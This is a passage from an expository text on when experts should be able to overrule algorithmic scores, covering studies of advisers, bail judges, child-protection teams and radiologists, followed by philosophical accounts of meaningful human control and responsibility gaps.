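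### When the expert's decision changes the outcome

An emergency doctor's decision to admit someone can be treated as a prediction, but many experts, such as university advisers, act to change what happens. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a trial at Georgia State University that randomly assigned 1,037 students to intensive or ordinary advising. In the intensive programme, five advisers used an early-warning system that identified students at risk. They held 5,269 meetings with the programme's 520 students and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave.

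Schechtman and colleagues call an adviser's action expertly targeted if it improves the student's result, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm doesn't have, and it works better because of that information. In one case, an adviser learned that a student had a medical condition that made walking difficult, and planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

They prove that data on records, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish that an action was expertly targeted. To see why, consider a group of students with identical records, half of whom receive a study plan. Of those with the plan, 80% pass, and of those without it, 60% pass. At least two explanations fit these figures:

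- The adviser gives the plan to the half of the students who have told her that they work at night. It raises their chance of passing from 40% to 80%. The other students have a 60% chance with or without it.
- The adviser hands out the plans at random, and a plan raises any student's chance from 60% to 80%.

Under the first explanation the adviser is an expert, while under the second a lottery would do just as well. An experiment that distributed the same number of plans by lottery could show which explanation is right, but collecting the same data on a million more students could not. In the experiment, the overall pass rate would drop from 70% to 60% if the first explanation is right and stay at 70% if the second is.

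The Georgia State trial compared two whole programmes, not advisers with a lottery. The intensive programme increased graduation after six years by 7%, but each of its advisers had about 150 students, half the university's usual number, so the benefit may have come from more attention rather than better targeting. None of the other ten institutions in the wider trial found a significant benefit.

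Schechtman and colleagues could still test a weaker claim. If advisers target help expertly, help should be related to results among students with similar records, unless two opposing effects cancel exactly. The researchers adapted ExpertTest to look for such a relation. They counted relations with worse results as well as better ones, because an adviser may rightly concentrate on students in trouble. After they removed students with missing data, the tests covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

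Five kinds of help passed the test. Students who worked on a degree planner with an adviser were more likely to have a high grade average that term, and students who received a recommended schedule were more likely to return the next term. The other three were associated with lower grades: asking a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule, and warning a student about progress towards the degree. The advisers' notes suggest that they often asked students to make an appointment because those students had missed earlier ones. The lower grades therefore don't show that the help did harm.

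Schechtman and colleagues tested 20 kinds of help in two directions, making 40 tests for each outcome and time period. About two of every 40 would pass at the 5% level by chance, even if advisers had no relevant knowledge and their help had no effect. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the passing results to 5%. After the correction, the five p-values were between 0.040 and 0.050, so all of them passed narrowly. The researchers applied the correction separately to each outcome and time period. A single correction for all the tests would have been stricter, and some or all of the five results might have failed it.

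A more serious problem is that the researchers matched students on little information. They relied on facts from enrolment, such as school grades and entrance-test scores, and left out the grades students had since earned at university. An adviser who warned students when their grades fell could therefore pass the test using information already in the university's database.

The paper estimates that two thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly reflected expert targeting. This figure includes every instance of the five kinds of help, even the routine ones. For example, advisers recommended a schedule to most students, and students who ask for next term's schedule usually already intend to come back.

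The notes are better evidence that advisers used unrecorded facts. One student had no permanent home, and another was at university mainly because of pressure from a father who had never been able to go. Advisers gave so many different reasons that a few extra boxes on a form would not have covered them. The notes don't show how those students would have done without the help.

### Judges and bail

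Judges deciding on bail also see things that a database lacks, such as how a defendant behaves in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges with a model that used only recorded facts, such as the charge and the defendant's criminal history. They estimated that the model could have reduced failures to appear in court by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by about 40% without increasing those failures.

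As one check on the selective labels problem, the researchers started with people lenient judges had released, so their later behaviour was known. They used the model to select which of these people to detain, until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The model did better than the stricter judges.

A model of the judges' own decisions, which leaves out whatever they noticed in the courtroom, also did better than the judges. Their impressions of defendants seem to have added more error than useful information. Some judges may still have known things that would have improved the model, just as the doctor with an error of 6 did. But the bail study is a strong reason not to give experts the final decision merely because they pass a test like ExpertTest, since they can have useful knowledge and still decide worse than a model that lacks it.

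### Models that read the whole file

Most of these models had little information: nine facts about a bleeding patient, a criminal record, or a student's enrolment form. Hospitals can now also give a model the doctors' notes. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), adding notes to coded data on drugs, procedures and conditions improved a standard measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk. The gains were modest, about 2.3% for death and 3.0% for readmission, but they suggest that a model can use some of what doctors know once they have written it down.

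Nobody seems to have run ExpertTest against a model with a patient's entire file. The closest work compares how well people and models interpret the same kind of material. One study, discussed in the digital medicine journal JMIR, compared second opinions from a language model and from physicians on real emergency cases, using hospital records from three stages, from arrival to admission. This comparison can show who interprets the record better, but not what the doctor at the bedside knew. Testing that would require treating doctors to write down their own predictions, so that researchers could check whether these helped to predict outcomes among patients to whom the model gave the same score.

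They would also need to use the file as it stood before she acted. A doctor who is worried by how a patient looks may order a scan, and the order enters the file before there is any result. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) sets out two requirements for such an action to pass the doctor's judgement on to a model. Her judgement has to distinguish patients who have the condition from those who don't, and the recorded action has to add something to the model's other inputs. Her judgement may then appear to add nothing to the predictions of a model that uses the order. If the hospital decided on that evidence that it no longer needed her to examine patients, the model would lose the orders that had improved its predictions.

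## What happens when people may overrule a score

To improve on a score by overruling it, an expert has to know something that isn't in the model and judge how much it should count against the score.

In the example of the hundred patients with identical records, the fifty with help at home had a 10% risk of harm and the fifty without it had a 50% risk. If a missed harm counts as three needless interventions, the model, which flagged everyone, made errors equivalent to 70 needless interventions. A nurse who knew which patients had help flagged only the fifty without it, and her errors were equivalent to 40.

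Suppose the nurse guesses from how the patients are dressed instead of asking about help, and her guesses are no better than chance. The fifty patients she flags are then a random half of the hundred, so she catches 15 harms, misses 15 and makes 35 needless interventions. Her weighted errors total 35 + 3 × 15 = 80, which is worse than the model's total.

Most people's impressions are somewhere between certain knowledge and a blind guess. If the nurse is right about a share q of the patients in each group, she misses 25 − 20q harms and makes 45 − 20q needless interventions. The total cost is

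45 − 20q + 3(25 − 20q) = 120 − 80q.

| Who decides | Harms caught | Harms missed | Needless interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, which flags everyone | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Nurse who is right about 50% of patients | 15 | 15 | 35 | 80 |
| Nurse who is right about 75% | 20 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Nurse who is right about all of them | 25 | 5 | 25 | 40 |

The nurse does better than the model only if she is right about more than 62.5% of the patients. A nurse who is right about 60% has real information, and with enough patients she would pass ExpertTest. But the patients she believes have help have an average risk of 26%, because she is wrong about four in ten of them. That is above the hospital's 25% cut-off, so she should flag them anyway.

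### Trusting the score too much or too little

A nurse can go wrong by overruling the model's score when she doesn't know better, or by following it when she does. If she is right about 60% of the patients and acts on every guess, her errors do 72 units of damage, compared with 70 if she had followed the model. If she is right about 90% and follows the model regardless, the damage is 70 instead of the 48 it could have been. Deferring too much is worse in this example, but that depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed harm were six times as bad as a needless intervention, overruling on weak guesses would add 41 units of damage, while ignoring good ones would add only 1.

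*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a mistaken recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by ordering an invasive test for a healthy patient. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

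Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong cases. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations (cited in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). An agency's reviewers could therefore intervene fairly often and still leave the algorithm's worst recommendations in place.

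### Adding a score to child-protection meetings

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can use a score well, from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. The county's child-protection agency receives more reports of suspected abuse and neglect than it can investigate. Teams of about five workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss the new reports and have to agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one in about 30% of cases.

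In the trial, some of these discussions included a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to remove the child and place them in foster care within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, and a score of 1 meant less than half a percent. The developers had trained the model on about 500,000 past records. It used several hundred facts, including some demographic ones but not race. Most of its predictive power came from the household's earlier contact with child protection.

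Someone read out the full report of the call before anyone looked up the score, so the team took into account the current allegation, which the model did not use. Workers could also look up nearly everything the model used, so the score mostly saved them from piecing together a long family history in a few minutes.

Over 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned households to two groups, and teams could see the score for only one of them. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

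Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with all six becoming less common. That result just passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The share of children with extremely high values on the index also fell by 60%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Later reports to the agency and removals from home did not change significantly. The hospital results are encouraging, but another trial could easily find a smaller effect.

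The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The children they did not investigate later came to somewhat less harm than the uninvestigated children in the other group, which suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries more often among the children they did visit, by about five percentage points from a base of 6%.

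The score helped teams that didn't follow it. Grimon and Mills suggest that it freed workers to think about the current allegation in light of the family's history. The meeting notes offer some support for this, since teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded teams to consider the family's past.

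There was also a good reason not to investigate every child with a high score. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so visiting them again might have achieved little. The score predicted risk, but the teams could also consider how much a visit would help.

### What would the score have done alone?

Complementarity means that a person and a model together decide better than either alone. The trial tested half of this claim, because it compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't. It couldn't include a group in which the score alone decided, since state law requires an investigation of some allegations and rules it out for others. Grimon and Mills estimated the missing result as follows:

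1. Take the children whose teams had no score and rank them by the score they would have had.
2. Suppose that investigators visit the 30% with the highest scores, the same share that the teams chose.
3. Where the team made the same choice as this rule, use the child's actual hospital record.
4. Where the team investigated a child and the rule would not have, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
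5. Where the rule would have investigated a child and the team did not, subtract an assumed benefit from the harm the child actually suffered, without going below the lowest possible value.

For example, if an uninvestigated child had a harm index of 0.8 and a visit was worth 0.5, the child would count as 0.3 under the rule. Nobody knows what a visit is worth, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

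Teams with the score did better than the rule if a visit reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, and about as well if it reduced harm by more. A reduction of one standard deviation would be very large, about twice the gap in harm between children whom the agency placed in foster care and other children. But the difference between the teams and the rule was too small to distinguish from chance. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that teams chose better with the score than without it, but much weaker evidence that they chose better than the rule.

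The fourth step favors the rule, because some of the visits the rule would have cancelled presumably protected children. The teams' true advantage over it may therefore be larger than the estimate. But the fifth step assumes that every visit is worth the same, and the rule is easy to beat because it ignores what the caller has just said. A model that used the call notes might do considerably better, and the trial did not compare the teams with such a model.

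Grimon and Mills also considered a milder change, in which the agency would have to investigate every child with a very high score. Teams that could not see the score left some children who scored 20 uninvestigated, and later harm among those children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, later harm among the uninvestigated children who scored 20 was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Requiring investigations would have helped much less once teams had the score, because they were already finding most of the children in danger.

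### When the number on the screen is wrong

The county around Pittsburgh had earlier introduced a similar score for workers who answer its child-protection hotline. It later discovered that a fault had made the software display incorrect scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and her colleagues used this fault to study whether the workers had followed the incorrect scores.

Workers often did not follow scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent investigators in almost 60% of the cases where the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the other cases. These choices look sensible, because more than half of the investigations in the underestimated cases led the agency to offer services, compared with 15% in the other cases.

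Workers found it harder to resist scores that were too high. The system labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without a visit. They sent investigators in 66% of all cases with this label and in 57% of the cases that were given it by mistake. The difference shows that workers resisted some of the wrong labels, but they still investigated most of the mislabelled cases. Some of these may have deserved an investigation for other reasons, since even a correct score is only a prediction.

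The workers could do this without any special insight. The fault had often replaced facts about a family's history with zeros in the model's inputs, but workers could still find the correct facts in the database. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Workers who had only ever used the score, or who saw nothing else, might not have done as well. The study also doesn't show whether workers realised that a number was wrong. They may just have acted on something alarming they heard in the call, which would have protected the child equally well.

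### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Judges in a large city in the eastern United States did much worse when they overruled a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided there between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant until trial. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

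A judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer of them miss a court date or commit a new offence. To avoid rewarding judges merely for being strict, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

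Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved, which is the selective labels problem again. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the judges who released nearly everyone with a low score to estimate how the detained ones would have behaved. When they instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

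With the better method, they estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better choosing their overrides at random.

The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm left out. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after dealing with another person's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release, although that arrest, however vivid, revealed almost nothing about the next defendant.

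The researchers could estimate what share of judges were skilled, but most judges had too few cases for the researchers to identify the skilled ones reliably. This makes it hard to adopt the obvious response, which is to let only skilled judges overrule the algorithm.

These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. The study is therefore good evidence about how judges use a few extra written facts, but weaker evidence about what they could learn from a proper conversation with the defendant.

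### Overruling a score for other reasons

People also decide whether to follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person then commits a crime.

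Elections have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The judges were probably protecting themselves from criticism, since they are unlikely to have known more about defendants just before an election than just after it.

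Overrides can also narrow or widen racial disparities. Lee and colleagues describe research by Cheng and others on the Pittsburgh hotline, where the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and workers' judgement reduced it to 9%. They also describe an earlier study by Albright in Kentucky, where judges more often overrode the recommended default to set harsher bail conditions when the defendant was Black.

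In the Colorado trial, having the score seems to have corrected the teams' judgment. Without it, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. With it, the two rates were similar. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain. The teams may also have corrected for problems in the score, since Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating strictly by score would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did.

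### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

People who have useful information and a good model can still combine the two badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the image either alone or with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI system had used.

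The history made the radiologists more accurate, so they could use information that the model lacked. The model's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the system's predictions, which helped when the system was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves.

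The second mistake can make a radiologist too confident. Suppose that half the patients have pneumonia and that a certain shadow is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of pneumonia at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If an AI system also reports 80% because of the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. If she treats its report as separate evidence, she will multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and put the chance at 94%.

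A radiologist who gives a prediction too little weight loses some of its value but does no worse than she would without it, whereas one who counts the same evidence twice can do worse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, a hospital should leave most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI system alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, giving them the predictions would be worthwhile in many more cases.

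The AI system came from research published in 2019 and used only images. A newer one might be more accurate or also use the patient's history, which would leave the radiologist with less to add. But a better system wouldn't by itself stop people from counting the same shadow twice.

### Admissions officers who saw different scores

A score can also have almost no effect on the people who see it. Lee and colleagues worked with a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on past admissions. They built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

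Applicants were about equally likely to get in whichever of the two models' scores the officers saw, even when the scores were far apart. This is reassuring for applicants whose admission would otherwise depend on an arbitrary choice between models. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters and had to put together a whole class, so they had plenty of other grounds for a decision.

This result doesn't show that the officers used the score well, because officers who sensibly gave it a small role and officers who never looked at it could produce the same result. The experiment also didn't test whether the decisions were right, since a university has several competing aims and no agreed measure of the best class. It provides evidence against automation bias in this office, but not for complementarity.

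### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each study compared.

| Study | What people had that the model lacked | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | The current allegation | Teams without the score | Less harm to children |
| Grimon and Mills | The current allegation | Estimate for the score alone | Slightly better, but within the margin of error |
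| Angelova and colleagues | A few more facts in a report | Algorithm alone, at the same release rate | 90% of judges did worse |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Clinical history, in some cases | Radiologists without AI | No average improvement |

A person who may overrule a score can do better than she would without it and still do worse than the model alone. The errors of the nurse who guesses from patients' clothes add up to a loss of 80. If she responds to the score by flagging a random half of the patients she would have passed over, the loss falls to 75. A trial that compared her decisions with and without the score would show that it helped, but a study that compared her with the model would show that her overrides did harm, because the model's loss is only 70. The bail study therefore doesn't show that judges would decide better with no algorithm, nor does the child-protection trial show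 that teams are better than every algorithm.

The people in these studies also had very different advantages over the model. In every case, the child-protection teams heard about the current allegation, which often determined whether the law allowed or required an investigation. Most of the judges had only a short report. The model's quality matters too, because people who disagree with a better model will more often be wrong.

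But having something to add was not enough for the radiologists, whose clinical histories were clearly useful. This may be because they and the AI system looked at the same image, which made it easy to count the same evidence twice. The child-protection teams could more easily keep the score and the allegation apart, since they knew that the score summarised the family's past and that the allegation was new. Grimon and Mills cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others that fits this explanation. It suggests that people and AI are more likely to do well together when the people are better at the task than the system and know where their advantage lies.

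Grimon and Mills also suggest that it may be essential to keep some information from the algorithm, so that workers always have something to contribute. Their trial can't support that, because it didn't compare a model with few inputs to one with many. In the case of the hundred patients, adding help at home to the model's inputs would reduce the cost from 70 to 40 without anyone overruling it. Withholding that fact would give the nurse a reason to check the score, but the patients would be no better off than if the model had used it, and worse off whenever she guessed wrong.

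## Meaningful human control as a philosophical theory

Philosophers developed their theory of meaningful human control largely in response to a problem about responsibility. If a nurse overrules a score and a patient comes to harm, the hospital can ask her why she did it, but if a trained model makes the same mistake by itself, there may be nobody who can answer for it. The theory therefore covers responsibility for decisions as well as their quality.

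### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame people for what a machine does only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. A company that fits a lift with a worn cable could have done both. Matthias argued that learning machines are different, because their behaviour depends partly on experience that neither the maker nor the operator can predict. If such a machine does harm, it may be unfair to blame either one, and it makes little sense to blame the machine.

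The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. As Veluwenkamp (2022) explains, Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible for a robot's war crime, and found all three answers unattractive. Since the ethics of war requires someone we can justly hold responsible for deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such robots.

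Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp also separates two worries that people often confuse. One is that nobody is responsible, and the other is that somebody is but we can't find out who, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the system. Better records would help only with the second worry.

### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a solution in the debate about free will. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), according to which people are morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the mechanism that produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia, be moderately responsive to reasons and be the person's own.

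A mechanism is moderately responsive if it regularly recognises good reasons and would act on at least some of them. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see an injured person in the street and know that she ought to help, yet be unable to leave the house. Her phobia doesn't respond to the reason she recognises. Fischer and Ravizza consider how the mechanism that actually operated would behave if the reasons were different, and don't require that she could have acted differently on this occasion.

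A mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she has to see that her choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for the effects, and base these views on evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome because she chose that method. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well, but the mechanism isn't her own because somebody else put it there.

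Because people also act through machines and organisations, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include software, screens and officials as well as a person's mind. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition.

### The two conditions

Tracking requires a system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many people and devices come between a human being and the result. The system must also respond to the relevant facts. A commander's wish to spare children has no effect if the weapon can't detect them.

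For the facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If P is a relevant fact, a system tracks P when two things are true:

- If P were false, the system would not treat P as true.
- If P were true, the system would treat P as true.

A good record isn't enough to pass the test, because the test concerns what would happen in other circumstances. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It did well on photographs like those it had trained on, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

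Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who:

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to her morally because of those effects and her role.

The same person has to meet both (a) and (b). Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so tracing fails. The person doesn't have to be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be too drunk to control the car, but we trace the accident back to the decision to drink.

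### A claimant in hospital

Suppose an agency writes once a year to everyone who receives a disability benefit and stops the payments of people who don't reply within four weeks. The regulations excuse anyone who was too ill to answer. One claimant has a stroke the day before her letter arrives and spends six weeks in hospital. Her file contains the date of the letter and no reply, so the software recommends stopping her benefit. A reviewer checks the address, sees no reply, and confirms the recommendation.

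The reviewer is in the loop and can reject the recommendation, but tracking fails for the fact that the claimant is in hospital. The agency passes the first half of Nozick's test, since it wouldn't treat her as a patient if she were at home, but it fails the second half, since she is in hospital and it treats her as if she were at home. Her file looks the same as that of someone who has moved abroad, so the reviewer couldn't tell the difference by reading it more carefully.

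The problem might not show in the agency's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people fail to reply, and 20 of them are in hospital while the rest have no excuse. An agency that stops all 1,000 payments is right in 98% of cases. It is right so often because excuses are rare, just as an officer who dismisses every missile warning is always right if nobody attacks.

Now suppose there is no reviewer, but the software checks with the health service whether the claimant has been in hospital since the date of the letter. If she has, it keeps paying and sends another letter after she goes home. Her payments continue because she is in hospital and would have stopped if she weren't, so tracking succeeds for this fact even though nobody considers her case individually. The relevant reason comes from the legislators who excused ill people, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may respond to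 the reasons of legislators or designers rather than an operator's.

Whether tracing succeeds depends on who understands the check. Suppose the check leaves out private hospitals. The head of the benefits office meets both requirements if she knows this and knows that she must answer for the patients it misses. Nobody meets both if the software company keeps the omission to itself and considers any errors the agency's problem.

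| Arrangement | Tracking of hospital stays | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees only the file, and the company conceals what it omits | Fails | Fails |
| Reviewer sees only the file, and the head knows what it omits and that she must answer for it | Fails | Succeeds |
| Automatic check, and the head knows its limits and that she must answer for them | Succeeds for the hospitals covered | Succeeds |
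| Automatic check, and the company conceals its limits | Succeeds for the hospitals covered | Fails |

### Who has to supply the missing fact?

The hospital stay was not recorded at first. The theory requires the agency to respond to it but doesn't specify who must find out about it. The reviewer could telephone, the hospital could send a message, or the claimant's neighbour could bring in a note. Any of these would meet the requirement, because the "system" includes the people and procedures around the software.

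The case for a reviewer then depends partly on whether she is the best source of the missing information. An automatic check for hospital stays is probably cheaper and more reliable. But suppose the claimant can't read well, and the daughter who usually reads letters to her is away. A database is unlikely to contain that, and a conversation may be the only way to learn it.

An agency can also arrange things so that it doesn't need the fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars separate lanes if they can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, the agency could keep paying until it has spoken to the claimant, and later recover anything it shouldn't have paid. It would then treat the hospital patient correctly without knowing where she was, although it would lose some money to people who had moved abroad.

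It is harder to verify that a system responds to facts nobody records. Counting successful appeals would miss people too ill to appeal. A better method would be to visit a random sample of people whose payments the agency stopped and ask what happened. Officials might recognise a good excuse when they heard it, even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand.

Users have some duty to look for such problems in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare them to a pilot, who before take-off should check, or rely on others to check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. Designers have to make such checks possible. A new reviewer should therefore ask how she would learn that a claimant was in hospital. If she reports that she would have no way to learn this and the agency does nothing, the agency is mainly responsible for the resulting errors.

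No system can respond to every relevant fact, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Two agencies could therefore agree on the theory but disagree about whether a check that misses private hospitals is good enough.

### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for the same action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe a driver who steers right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work the next day. They arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences what the system does. Near reasons tend to be simple and immediate. Distant ones include long-term plans and the laws and norms of a society.

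They use the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's near reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it didn't respond well to his more distant reason, wanting to arrive safely, because it detected neither the lorry nor that he wasn't ready to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control, by making a system respond better to people's more distant reasons, as the automatic hospital check does for the agency.

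To show how designers might use the scale, they give an example with two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that the first rule allows.

In their illustration, Lucy dislikes the autopilot, and her car lets her drive manually through fog until she is about to hit a wreck. The car then steers around the wreck, because she also wants to get home safely. John comes across the same accident and wants to drive on. His car stops anyway, because the law requires him to help.

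A reviewer's nearest reason for confirming a recommendation may be to get through her queue. A more distant reason is to apply the regulations, which excuse ill people, so the two rules would continue the hospital patient's payments. But suppose the regulations had no exception for illness, and a compassionate official wanted to keep paying. Her reason would be nearer than the law, so the first rule would stop the payments. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules could give individuals more freedom, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons should prevail. The scale can help people notice when a system has ignored someone's plans or a law, but a reason's distance doesn't determine how much it should count.

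### Whose reasons count?

Suppose a minister wants to cut spending and knows that some of the people who lose their benefit will be in hospital. The system does what the minister wants, and the minister, who understands it, is plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and conclude that the weapon meets both conditions. They can accept this because they consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a morally good system.

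Veluwenkamp thinks tracking should exclude such cases. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. If you take an umbrella because you wrongly believe it will rain, you have a motivating reason but no normative one. He argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons because guidance control does. An addict who takes a drug acts on a strong motivating reason, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons to stop. On this view the minister's system fails the tracking condition, because the claimant's illness is a good reason to keep paying her, whatever the minister wants.

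This is a better account of what went wrong for the claimant, but it causes trouble elsewhere. Some supporters of the theory also use tracking to identify who is responsible, on the principle that people control a system if it follows their reasons. Veluwenkamp shows that this conflicts with some moral theories:

- Premise 1: An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system does harm.
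- Premise 2: Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
- Premise 3: If all normative reasons are the same for everyone, tracking can't play that part.
- Conclusion: The account is incompatible with moral theories on which all reasons are the same for everyone.

Classical utilitarianism is one such theory. It makes the claimant's suffering as much a reason for the programmer as for the minister, so a system that responds to that suffering isn't following one person's reasons more than another's. Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses: reject these moral theories, return to motivating reasons, or give up premise 2 and let tracing alone determine who is responsible. He prefers the third. It works well in the hospital case, where tracking identifies the mistake and tracing identifies who is responsible for it.

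But a system that followed only good reasons might be too controlling. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will bet his child's college fund. It is a terrible decision, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One solution is to limit which reasons a system should consider, so that a car has to drive safely but doesn't assess its passenger's destination. Somebody then has to set the limits, which may be as controversial as the reasons themselves.

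### Reasons that do not settle one answer

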